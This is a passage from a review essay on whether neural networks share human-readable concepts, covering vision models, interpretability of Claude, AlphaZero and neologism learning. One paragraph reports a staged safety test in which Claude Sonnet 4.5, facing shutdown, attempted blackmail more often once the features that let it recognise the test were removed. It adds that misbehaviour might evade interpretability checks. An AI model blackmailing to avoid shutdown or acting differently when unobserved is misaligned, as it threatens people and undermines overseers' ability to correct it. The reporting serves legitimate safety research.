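Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most convincing, even though its scores are the lowest. In the random version, a faint visible trace of the new class might have leaked into the altered pictures, and Gabriel Goh found that such leakage could account for a small part of the accuracy. In the fixed version, a network that learned what dogs visibly look like would call them cats and score worse than chance, so it can do well only by learning the patterns that people don't notice.

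Ilyas and colleagues also trained networks of five designs on the second kind of picture. The original network's adversarial images most often fooled the designs that learned most from these pictures. Networks therefore seem to share some non-robust features that people don't use.

The explanation doesn't cover every adversarial image. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that carry no useful pattern, so a network trained on them learns nothing about ordinary photographs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such images "adversarial bugs" and treats them as weaknesses specific to one network.

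### Whether the machine's patterns are real

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner asks whether people would use non-robust features in their own categories if they could recognise them. These features pass the usual test of a good predictor, since they work on new photographs. People may miss them only because human eyes aren't sharp enough, or because human minds can't take in fine patterns that extend across a whole image. If people would use them, a network that relies on them is no more mistaken than a bird that responds to ultraviolet markings. People can also detect some of what networks respond to. Buckner cites an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give to adversarial images, and did much better than chance on most of them.

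This argument mainly supports the observer-relative view. In it, two observers both track something real in the same photographs but rely on different patterns because they perceive different things. It also shows that a pattern can exist in the world and predict well without every capable mind converging on it.

A supporter of the world-given view can reply that a natural kind such as gold supports many predictions, whereas Ilyas and colleagues showed only that non-robust features predict labels for photographs from the same collection. Some of these features may have nothing to do with the things photographed. For example, if photographers tended to use one kind of lens for birds and another for ships, traces of the lens would predict the label. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that some non-robust features are artefacts of the dataset, like these lens traces,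 while others are closely tied to patterns that people see. Buckner calls for a theory of such artefacts. Researchers could test whether the features still work on photographs taken by other people with other cameras, and whether they predict anything besides the label.

### Classifiers that look at several resolutions

If networks and people differ because of how they take in images, a network that takes them in more as people do should make more humanlike mistakes. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, point out that people see an object from many distances and through constant small eye movements, while a classifier gets one sharp, still image. They gave their classifier four copies of each picture at once, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, with random noise and small shifts. They also combined predictions from several layers, because they had found that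 an attack on a network's final answer leaves its middle layers mostly unaffected. For example, when the last layer classifies an altered picture of a dog as a car, the layers before it still classify it as a dog.

When attacks on this classifier were allowed to make large changes to an image, the results made sense to people. One attack turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark contour and reusing the cloud's white as snow. Others turned an elephant into a dinosaur by making it green and spiky, and a pear into two apples by adding an edge that divided it. The classifier's new labels are hardly errors, since a person would also see a mountain or a pair of apples in the altered pictures. Kulveit's claim that agreement with people depends on a network's design is based on this work.

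The classifier was much less human-like when the changes were small. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that it withstood most standard attacks, but Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that those attacks had been too weak. The classifier's randomness and its way of combining layers hid the direction in which an attacker should change the image. Zhang and colleagues attacked a version that averaged the layers, then used the resulting images on the original classifier. With changes of about 3% per pixel, its accuracy fell to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on the harder CIFAR-100, compared with 62% and 48% under the standard attacks. Only some of the successful changes looked meaningful.

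The design therefore brought the classifier's response to large changes closer to people's, as the shared-pressure view would predict, but it didn't remove the patterns that only the machine uses. Fort and Lakshminarayanan mention that adversarial images can partly fool people who see them only very briefly, which suggests that time matters too.

### Images that a network treats as the same

An adversarial image looks unchanged to people but changes a network's response. A *model metamer*, by contrast, produces almost the same activity in a network as a natural image does, whatever it looks like to people. For Uexküll's tick, a warm membrane that smelled of butyric acid would presumably be a metamer of a mammal. Researchers can use metamers to find out what information a network has discarded.

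Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers by recording a network's activity at one stage in response to a photograph. They then adjusted the pixels of random noise, step by step, until it produced nearly the same activity at that stage. Each stage depends only on the one before it, so the later stages matched as well, including the network's answer. If people and the network ignore the same differences, people should recognise the same kind of object in the metamer as in the photograph.

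In the first experiment, 22 people sorted photographs and metamers from five networks into 16 categories, where guessing would be right about 6% of the time. They recognised metamers from the early stages, which closely resemble the original photographs. Their accuracy fell at later stages and was near chance at the last ones, where many of the metamers looked like noise. The networks still recognised these images as accurately as the photographs. People's wrong answers for the late-stage images showed no detectable pattern, so the participants don't seem to have seen some other object instead.

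The result held for five networks trained on larger collections, for networks trained without labels, and for networks that recognise spoken words. Three of those five had been among the top four on Brain-Score, so a network can have high predictivity on ordinary images and still fail in this way.

Other networks also failed to recognise most metamers from the late stages of ResNet50, and the metamers that people found easier to recognise were also easier for other networks. So although the adversarial images showed that networks share some of the patterns they respond to, much of what a network ignores is peculiar to that network. This is less of a problem for the world-given view than it would be if all machines shared a large set of concepts that people lack, because imperfect learners can be expected to have individual quirks. But it is some evidence against the claim that capable networks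 are already close to a single representation.

Researchers can remove some of the quirks by *adversarial training*, which means making adversarial images throughout training and teaching the network to label them as people would. This made metamers easier for people and other networks to recognise, but training with random noise of the same size didn't. Even so, metamers from the late stages remained harder to recognise than photographs in every network that Feather and colleagues tested.

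People might have quirks like these too. Nobody can make a human metamer this way, because that would require reading and matching the activity of a whole stage of someone's visual system. Feather and colleagues argue that recognition doesn't require these quirks, because changes to training and design reduced them in networks. This result shows that a recognition system can have fewer quirks, but not that human brains have few.

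### Shape and texture

People recognize objects mostly by their shape, while networks often rely on their surface. Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed this with *cue-conflict images*, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Adults choose the shape about 95% of the time, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025).

*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard vision networks still mostly follow texture, and that guidance from language during training shifts them markedly towards shape. Starting with line drawings had a similar effect in *Learning More by Seeing Less* (2025). *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports the largest improvement, in networks trained on images that imitate how a child's vision develops. One version chose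 the shape 83% of the time, but its accuracy was 4.3 percentage points lower. The version with the strongest shape preference reached the human range, which starts at the 88% average for children aged four to six. All the other networks in the comparison, including large models that combine vision and language, scored lower. This is good evidence for the shared-pressure view, because the networks' choices became more human when researchers made their training experience more like people's.

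These numbers make the score look more reliable than it is. *Visual Anagrams* shows that removing texture from the background of the test images raises a network's score, even though the network hasn't changed. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) reports that people often disagreed about the textures in the standard images. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.73 for shape but 0.29 for texture. With a new set of images, agreement rose to 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture.

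A network that prefers shape may still differ from people in other ways. Feather and colleagues found that metamers from networks trained to rely less on texture were just as hard for people to recognise. People also use texture for some purposes, such as judging how far a surface slants away from them. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) reports that models combining vision and language fail at this, although the visual parts of the four models it examined carry information about the slant. The models seem to have trouble putting that information into words.

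### Objects shaped like animals

A mug shaped like a cow looks like an animal but is used as a mug. In a 2019 experiment by Stefania Bracci and colleagues, the later part of people's visual cortex represented such objects much as it did real animals, while neural networks grouped them with ordinary objects. In *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* (2024), Duyck, Costantino and colleagues investigated what kind of training would make a network respond as people do.

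They showed several networks 33 pictures each of animals, animal-shaped objects and ordinary objects. The table gives the average distance between representations, on a scale where 1 is the average for all pairs of pictures in that network. All the networks except CLIP are versions of AlexNet.

| Network's training or design | Animal-shaped objects to animals | Animal-shaped objects to ordinary objects |
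|---|---|---|
| Standard photographs | 1.18 | 0.77 |
| Animals against objects | 1.62 | 0.38 |
| Faces, bodies and objects | 1.52 | 0.38 |
| Photographs with misleading texture | 1.17 | 0.81 |
| Categories common in daily life | 1.15 | 0.81 |
| Added feedback connections | 1.21 | 0.73 |
| Captioned images (CLIP) | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Animal-shaped objects labelled as animals | 0.53 | 1.47 |

Only the last kind of training produced the human grouping. CLIP fell halfway between, and a captioning program built on it described the cow-shaped cup as a coffee cup "with a cow on it". The network in the last row also matched the later part of the visual cortex better than the standard network, with a correlation of 0.18 compared with 0.08. That is still low, and the comparison used only 27 of the pictures.

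A network grouped the objects with animals after the researchers taught it to, which is hardly surprising, though it did so for pictures it had never seen. The failures are more informative because they rule out several general explanations, including the preference for shape. Duyck and colleagues think children may learn the grouping from toys, which many of them encounter before the real animals. Evolution could also have produced it, since overlooking an animal may be worse than mistaking an object for one.

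Either explanation would fit the shared-pressure view. The world-given view has more difficulty, because the networks' grouping is arguably the better guide to how the object will behave. A cow-shaped mug behaves like other mugs, not like a cow. People know this, so their concept of a mug may match the networks' even though their visual cortex groups the cow-shaped mug with cows.

### Brain models and strange images

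A fitted rule that predicts a brain's responses to ordinary pictures can also fail on unfamiliar ones. Ren and Bashivan (2024), in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?*, used recordings from V4, an area before the inferior temporal cortex in the macaque visual pathway. The monkeys had seen both images of realistic objects on unrelated backgrounds and computer-generated patterns with no nameable object.

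Ren and Bashivan fitted rules that used 38 networks to predict neurons' responses to pictures of objects, then tested the rules on new pictures of objects and on the patterns. With ResNet50, predictions correlated above 0.6 with the real responses at 85% of recording sites for the new objects, but at only 38% of sites for the patterns. A rule fitted to the patterns instead predicted responses to other patterns better, but hardly worked for objects. The network apparently contained enough information to predict the neurons' responses to either kind of image, but no single fitted rule worked well for both.

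Networks that were better at recognising objects in unusual pictures, such as sketches, were no better at predicting the neurons' responses to the patterns. Adversarially trained networks often did predict them better, although the most robust of these had no particular advantage over the others. Feather and colleagues found the same with metamers, which were easier to recognise when they came from adversarially trained networks, but not reliably easier when those networks were more robust. Adversarial training seems to bring networks closer to primate vision through something other than the robustness it produces, and neither group has identified what.

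## Whether the concepts machines share are ones people can read

Two networks could share a concept that no person would recognise. A *legible concept* is one that people can identify, describe and use to predict what the machine will do. A concept may meet only part of this definition. Suppose a network sorts photographs of mushrooms into edible and poisonous, and people find a pattern of activity inside it that appears whenever a mushroom has a red cap. They can name the pattern, but the name helps them predict the network's answers only if those answers depend on the pattern. Even then, the network may also rely on a smudge that one photographer's lens left on many of the poisonous examples. People who knew only about the red caps could make wrong predictions about photographs with the smudge. Separate evidence is therefore needed to show that people can name a concept, that they can use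 it to predict the network's answers, and that they have found everything the network relies on.

### What 162 vision models share

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, studied which parts of a vision model recur in other models, and whether people can name them. Their 162 models varied widely in design, training task and training images. The researchers gave every model the same 22,248 photographs, twelve for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and proceeded as follows:

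1. For each model, they recorded the activity in the second-to-last layer and calculated how similar every pair of photographs was.
2. They summarised these similarities with 50 *dimensions*. A dimension gives each photograph a weight of zero or more, and two photographs count as similar if they have high weights on the same dimensions. One dimension might give high weights to food, another to round metallic things.
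3. To compare two models, they paired each dimension in one with a single dimension in the other, choosing the pairs that made the total agreement as large as possible.
4. They corrected for chance by shuffling the photographs, much as Gröger and colleagues did, and averaged each dimension's agreement with its partners in the other 161 models.

The agreement between two dimensions *w* and *v* is

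(*w* · *v*)² / (|*w*|² |*v*|²)

which is 1 if their weights are in the same proportions and 0 if no photograph has a weight on both. Suppose each dimension gives equal weight to 100 photographs and none to the rest. If they have 50 photographs in common, the agreement is 0.25, and if they have 80 in common, it is 0.64.

The 8,100 dimensions scored from almost 0 to 0.54. When the researchers summarised one model again from a different random starting point, the typical agreement was 0.84. Even the most widely shared dimension therefore recurred less reliably across models than a typical dimension did when the same model was summarised again.

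Mahner and colleagues then chose 1,059 representative dimensions and showed people the 64 photographs with the highest weights on each, with no more than one photograph of any kind of object. People judged whether the photographs had a common concept, a common look, both or neither. They chose "neither" for 78% of the least shared dimensions but only 4% of the most shared ones. They saw a common concept, with or without a common look, for 80% of the most shared dimensions.

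A typical rater agreed with the majority only about two-thirds of the time, so the individual labels are rough. But the same trend appeared in a test that used no raters. The more widely shared a dimension was, the better the researchers could predict its weights from the objects' names, with a correlation of 0.62. They also tried predicting the weights from colour, contrast and similar image statistics, but their success was unrelated to how widely the dimension was shared.

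The models' earlier layers had higher sharing scores, but people saw a common concept in only 17% of the dimensions near the input, so networks can evidently share a dimension without its being a concept.

### What produces the sharing

Mahner and colleagues found that how much a model shared had almost no correlation with its accuracy on ImageNet (−0.04) or its size (0.08), and didn't differ reliably between designs. Huh and colleagues would expect more capable models to share more. Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single choice of design, training goal or data explains the sharing, and suggest that the shared dimensions reflect the visual world itself.

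But training goals mattered in one of their own comparisons. Twenty-five networks had the same design and training images but learned different tasks, such as recognising objects, estimating depth or removing noise from a picture. All of them shared less than most other models, and within the group, those that learned to recognise objects or scenes shared the most. Training images may matter too. A network trained only on faces scored 0.056 on average, while one of the same design trained on the varied photographs of ImageNet scored 0.106. These differences fit the shared-pressure view.

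Untrained networks also shared dimensions with one another. Their average agreement was 0.223, slightly higher than the 0.196 among trained models, so the networks' design and the photographs can produce substantial agreement without training. Untrained networks had little in common with trained models, with an average score of 0.047, compared with 0.030 for random noise. Training therefore seems to change which dimensions networks share more than how many they share.

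Trained models whose dimensions were more widely shared with other models were better at predicting responses in the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques, with a correlation of 0.74 across models. They were also better at predicting which of three objects people would call the odd one out (0.76). Within a model, the more widely shared half of the dimensions correctly predicted 42% of these choices on average, and the other half 37%. Guessing would get 33%, so even the more widely shared half predicted people's choices only weakly.

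Among untrained networks, sharing had almost no correlation with how well they predicted the macaques' neurons. This makes it unlikely that what networks share matches the brain simply because it is shared. Sharing was still correlated with better predictions of people's choices, which suggests that those choices partly depend on simple properties of the photographs.

### The human hand in the experiment

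People influenced every stage of this study, which could make the shared dimensions look more human than they are. The images show things that people have names for, with a dozen pictures per name, so any model that separates these things well is likely to group them roughly by name. Mahner and colleagues also acknowledge that their models were mostly developed for tasks that people find useful.

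The raters could recognise only similarities for which they already had a concept. They also had only about twenty seconds per judgment, since a session of 18 took about six minutes. "Neither" therefore means that untrained people saw nothing in common in that time, and a camera engineer or a botanist might have seen more.

The researchers repeated the comparison with photographs of objects in cluttered scenes, and the ranking of models stayed much the same. This answers the worry about tidy pictures, but the new photographs still showed everyday objects, and a stable ranking doesn't show that people can read what the models share. The macaque results are a better answer, because the animals weren't asked to name anything. After the researchers accounted for how closely each model's dimensions followed the 1,854 kinds of object, the link between sharing and the macaques' neurons was just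 as strong, while the link with people's choices weakened from 0.76 to 0.58.

The researchers also tested whether models agree *within* a kind, such as on how to arrange twelve photographs of dogs, and found no more agreement than chance would produce. Twelve photographs may be too few to detect any, but Koepke and colleagues found that the agreement between pictures and text faded at fine detail. The researchers' study is therefore good evidence that models share broad groupings that people can name, at least when the pictures show nameable things. It can't rule out shared groupings that people have no name for, because the pictures gave such groupings little chance to appear.

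### The dimensions that models don't share

Even if people could read every widely shared dimension, they would miss much of how each model organises photographs. Mahner and colleagues removed one dimension at a time and measured how much worse the remaining dimensions reproduced the model's similarities. Widely shared dimensions contributed hardly any more than rare ones. The correlation between how widely a dimension was shared and how much it contributed was 0.01 across all dimensions, and typically 0.08 within a model.

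Some of the unreadable dimensions may come from the method, which has to fit each model's similarities into 50 lists of positive weights. If a model stores a concept in a form that doesn't fit, the method may split it into fragments that mean nothing on their own. The measure of contribution also shows only how much a dimension matters to the model's organisation, not to its answers. Pinier and colleagues' experiment, which disabled brain-like attention heads, shows that the two can differ.

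### Training models towards human judgments

Researchers can also try to make a model's organisation more human. Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, adjusted one vision model to agree with people's judgments of similarity, then trained other models to reproduce that model's judgments. Mahner and colleagues compared nine of the retrained models with the originals.

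| Average across nine models | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing with other vision models | 0.203 | 0.258 |
| Human odd-one-out choices predicted | 48% | 58% |
| Correlation with macaque neurons' responses | 0.35 | 0.40 |

Eight of the nine models became more like ordinary models, which suggests that some of the dimensions vision models share are ones people also use.

All three measures use activity inside the model, so the training changed more than the final output. The training was designed to improve predictions of people's choices, so that gain is unsurprising. The gain on the macaques' neurons is more informative, because the training was not designed to produce it.

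But a model can reorganise without acquiring new concepts. The original and retrained models may share the same groupings and differ only in how much emphasis they give each one, like the two minds that sorted objects by shape and by kind. Because the dimensions come from similarities, a change in emphasis alone could raise all three scores. Researchers could test this by fitting a linear rule that predicts the retrained model's activity from the original's. If the rule worked almost perfectly on new pictures, the training would have changed only how much emphasis the model gives to concepts it already had.

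### Words inside a language model

To find out whether a readable pattern affects what a model does, researchers have to change the pattern and see what happens. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for activity that represents words a model could later produce, whether or not it produces them.

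A language model works in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. If *h* is the activity at some layer, a small change in *h* alters the activity in the final layer, and so the chance of each token. The effect depends on the text, so the researchers averaged it over a thousand texts and over positions within them:

*J* = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*

This matrix describes how, on average, a small change at one layer affects what the model produces at that point or later. Combined with the model's rule for turning final activity into tokens, it gives one direction of activity for each token. The averaging is meant to separate concepts the model could put into words in many contexts from the word it is about to produce. Gurnee and colleagues use the term *J-space* for the activity they can build from a few of these directions.

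In one test, researchers asked a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The direction for *spider* was active in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped its activity with that of the direction for *ant*, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

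The researchers used other swaps to test whether one pattern supports several inferences, as a concept should. Replacing *France* with *China* changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps gave the expected answer, and 101 did when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. This is better evidence of a concept people can read than any of the ratings of vision models, because people could use the name they gave the pattern to correctly predict several different answers.

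The J-space accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity. To test how much it mattered, the researchers split each concept's representation into the part inside the J-space, which held about 6% or 7% of the representation's variation, and the remainder. They then told the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and swapped one of the two parts for that of another item before the model answered. The new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they swapped only the J-space part, and in 5% when they swapped the remainder.

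In their vision study, Mahner and colleagues also measured a dimension's importance by how much variation it explained, but in Claude a small share of the variation had most of the effect on its answers. The dimensions that people can't read could therefore matter much less, or much more, to a vision model's answers than to its organisation. Finding out would require disabling them and recording which answers change.

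### What the words leave out

Many of a language model's abilities don't depend on the J-space. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for *Spanish* with the one for *French*. When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, Claude changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still detect a French sentence that the researchers had inserted. The model evidently had information about the language elsewhere, and a person who read only the J-space would have predicted a continuation in French.

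Removing the ten most active J-space directions at each position also had uneven effects. The heaviest form of removal reduced accuracy to nearly zero on questions with an unspoken middle step, but it hardly affected multiple-choice questions or judging whether a text was positive or negative. Anthropic reports in its summary that the J-space plays no part in most of what a language model does, including writing fluently, using correct grammar and recalling simple facts.

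The gap in coverage matters most when people use such readings to check whether a model is safe. In one staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. Directions for *fake* and *fictional* were active while the model processed the prompt. When the researchers removed these and related directions, the share of responses that described the scenario as a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The reading had correctly shown one reason the model behaved well. But Gurnee and colleagues warn that well-practised misbehaviour might bypass the J-space, as writing in Spanish does.

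The J-space also can't show how human a language model's concepts are in general, because the method can find only concepts that match a single token. Even *prompt injection*, the name for hidden instructions that hijack a model, appears as two tokens that a reader has to put together. A concept with no name in any language might not appear at all.

### Features across language models

Anthropic made Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, so the experiments on them don't show that separately developed models share these concepts. Hugging Face's *J-Space* repeats a small example on an open model, which shows that the method also works outside Claude, but not that the two models have matching concepts.

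Other researchers have compared language models using *sparse autoencoders*, which are networks that redescribe a model's activity as a combination of a few *features* from a long list. People can often name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. In *Towards Universality*, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this method on a transformer and on Mamba, a language model with a different design, and found that most features in one had a similar feature in the other. This suggests that models with different designs can learn similar readable features. But both models were trained on the same text, so the result doesn't show whether the features are similar because of the world or because of that particular text.

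A failure to find a match is even harder to interpret. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, applied the method repeatedly to one layer of the same language model, changing only the random starting point, and 30% of the features recurred. If the method finds a feature in one company's model but not in another's, the second model may lack it, or the method may have divided the same activity differently. Comparisons between models therefore need a benchmark like the one Mahner and colleagues got by summarising the same vision model again.

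Jha and colleagues' translations between text models avoid this problem because they don't depend on a list of features. But they match whole passages, so they don't show which nameable concepts the models share. A more direct test would be to replace the concept *France* with *China* in models from several companies and check whether the same conclusions change in each. Numbers would be especially informative, because swapping them often failed in Claude. If it also failed in the other models, the models might share a way of handling small numbers that the words for numbers don't capture.

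## Whether people can learn concepts that began in machines

People who can't recognise a concept inside a machine may still be able to learn it, as they learned what a honeybee's dance means to other bees. Wentworth's version of the world-given view implies that they can, since he expects capable minds to pick up new abstractions when they need them. On the observer-relative view, people may be unable to learn some machine concepts because these depend on patterns that human senses can't detect or human memory can't hold, as Buckner suggested about adversarial images.

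### Olah's conjecture

In 2019, Chris Olah led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described Olah's conjecture about when the networks' concepts would become unfamiliar, but warned that the wording was his own interpretation of Olah (*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, posted as evhub, 2019).

The simplest models, such as a straight line fitted to data, are easy to understand. Somewhat larger models are confusing, which Olah attributed to their limited capacity. They can't express the concepts they need, so they use muddled substitutes. As models approach human ability, their concepts become clearer. Beyond human ability, the concepts stay clear but become alien to people.

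Olah had seen the third stage, since he found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to read than the older and weaker AlexNet. The last stage was a guess. Hubinger suspected that any decline would reflect the limits of an unaided human reader, and that a reader with help from AI might keep up. The conjecture also affects another of Olah's hopes, described in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, that people could use networks like microscopes. They would train a network to predict something, then examine what it had learned about the world. If the best networks have alien concepts, people will have to learn those concepts before they can learn about the world this way.

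Evidence since then has been indirect. Linsley and colleagues found what looks like a similar rise and fall in image classifiers' agreement with people, but the most accurate classifiers were using features such as watermarks, which people understand once someone points them out. Mahner and colleagues found that the dimensions vision models share most widely are also the easiest to interpret, but more accurate models didn't share more.

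Chess programs are a better test of the last stage, because they have been superhuman for decades. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, yet McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between its representations and human chess concepts. So a program can evidently surpass people and still share many of their concepts.

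In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied a different network, which plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They fitted simple classifiers to its activity to detect six human concepts, such as control of the centre. In the early layers the best classifiers were right up to about 85% of the time, but by layer 15 of 18 most were right only 50% to 65% of the time. The classifiers also did worse on games that began with the pieces shuffled. For example, accuracy in detecting well-placed knights fell from 84% to 72%.

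Lomasov and colleagues conclude that networks become more alien as they get better at chess. But their experiment compares layers of one network, while Olah's conjecture is about networks of increasing ability. The last layers of any chess network have to produce a move, so they may drop information about the position that is no longer useful for that. A classifier's failure to find a human concept also doesn't show whether the network has a crisp alien one instead.

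### Finding AlphaZero's own concepts

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such concepts and tried to teach them to people. They define a concept as a concise unit of knowledge that helps whoever learns it solve a task.

AlphaZero combines a network with a search through possible continuations of the game. For each position, the researchers compared the continuation it preferred with one it rejected. Let *z*⁺ be the activity of one layer at a given step of the preferred continuation, and *z*⁻ the activity at the same step of the rejected one. They looked for the smallest set of weights *v* for which

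*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step. (Weights of zero would satisfy this trivially, so the method has to exclude them.) Suppose that one unit's activity goes 2, 3, 5 in the preferred line and 2, 2, 1 in the rejected one, while another goes 4, 1, 3 and 3, 2, 3. Putting all the weight on the first unit meets the condition, but putting it on the second fails at the middle step. The first unit might therefore track what AlphaZero was trying to achieve. When a plan aims to prevent something, the inequality runs the other way. The researchers also used several rejected lines that branched off at different points, which makes an accidental fit less likely.

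To find advanced concepts, the researchers used positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale of playing strength, so the stronger should score about 61% against the weaker. They then filtered the candidate concepts in two ways.

The first filter tested whether another program could learn the concept. For each candidate concept, the researchers collected positions in which the concept seemed to guide AlphaZero's plan. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished version on fewer than a fifth of these positions. They trained it on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. Students trained on a concept's positions improved more on that concept than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. But they also improved more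 when tested on random positions, so some of what they learned was probably general chess skill.

The second filter tested each concept for novelty. The researchers recorded the network's activity on positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games, and extracted the main patterns in each set. They kept a concept only if they could rebuild its weights more accurately from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in the grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

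The novelty filter measures what people have played, which isn't quite the same as what they know. It would count an idea as new even if grandmasters understood it but rarely got the chance to use it, or avoided it because it was too risky in a timed game against a human opponent.

### Teaching the grandmasters

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase:

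1. They tried to find the best continuation in a set of positions.
2. They studied the same positions alongside AlphaZero's continuations.
3. They tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts.

Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to or described the concepts in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
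| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to its natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the cover around Black's king, so White could give up the queen for a bishop and a knight several moves later. Without that weakness, the sacrifice would have lost. On this concept the grandmaster improved from none out of four to two out of four, and called one of the ideas useful but "not natural".

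The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about one time in 18. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that error looks too small. Unless they calculated it in some other way, it should be at least 0.3 for eight gains, three zeros and two losses that add up to 11 puzzles. The gain is probably real, but it is less certain than the reported error suggests.

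It is harder to tell what caused the gain. The later puzzles may have been easier, though the researchers divided the puzzles at random. They also acknowledge that phase 2 may have primed the players to look for strange moves, and they present the study as a proof of concept. The grandmasters had no comparison group, whereas the student networks were compared with networks trained on random positions. Researchers could add a comparison by teaching players some concepts and testing them on others. If the players improved just as much on the concepts they hadn't studied, they would have learned something about AlphaZero's general style.

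Even on the most favourable reading, what the grandmasters learned met only part of the definition of a legible concept. They could use it to predict AlphaZero's moves in new positions, and so pass a transfer test. But Schut and colleagues concede that it isn't clear exactly what the puzzles for one concept have in common, and they doubt that their own descriptions fully capture the concepts. They suggest that AlphaZero differs from people partly because it gives less weight to the value of pieces and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. If that's right, many of its concepts may be familiar ideas in unfamiliar combinations, which would make them easier to teach than entirely new ones.

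### What changed in Go

The grandmasters had a few study sessions, whereas professional Go players have had superhuman programs to study with since AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. It used a superhuman program to estimate the quality of the moves by generating 58 billion alternative game patterns and comparing win rates.

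Players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had played before, and Shin and colleagues found that these novel moves became associated with better decisions. The researchers suggest that the programs may have encouraged players to abandon traditional strategies and explore.

This is a far larger sample than four grandmasters, and it concerns real games. But it can't show that players learned concepts from the machines. A professional could memorise a program's favourite openings without knowing why they work, or could become more adventurous after seeing that tradition was wrong about some moves. Either would produce more novelty and better play. The whole profession also got access to the programs at around the same time, so it is hard to separate their influence from that of other changes in those years. To find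 evidence of concepts, researchers would need to check whether players who had studied a particular idea applied it in positions they couldn't have memorised.

### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues taught with puzzles partly because they had no words for what they were teaching. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose inventing words for such concepts. They argue that people and machines have different concepts, so understanding a machine is a communication problem. In their view, a good new word is general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative. They demonstrated the idea with one word that controlled the length of a language model's answers and another that made them more varied.

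Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested it more thoroughly on Gemma, a small language model from Google:

1. They added a new word to the model's vocabulary. A model stores each word as a list of numbers, and they started this one with the numbers for an ordinary word such as "single".
2. They wrote requests that ended by asking for an answer of the new kind, and paired them with answers that had some property, such as flattering the user.
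3. They adjusted the new word's numbers until the model tended to produce such answers, leaving the rest of the model unchanged.
4. They asked the model what the word meant.
5. They replaced the word with the model's explanation in new requests, and checked whether the answers still had the property.

The last step is needed because a model's explanation of its own behaviour may be made up. The table shows how far each kind of request moved the model from its usual answers (0%) to those in the training examples (100%).

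| Property | New word | Long explanation | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

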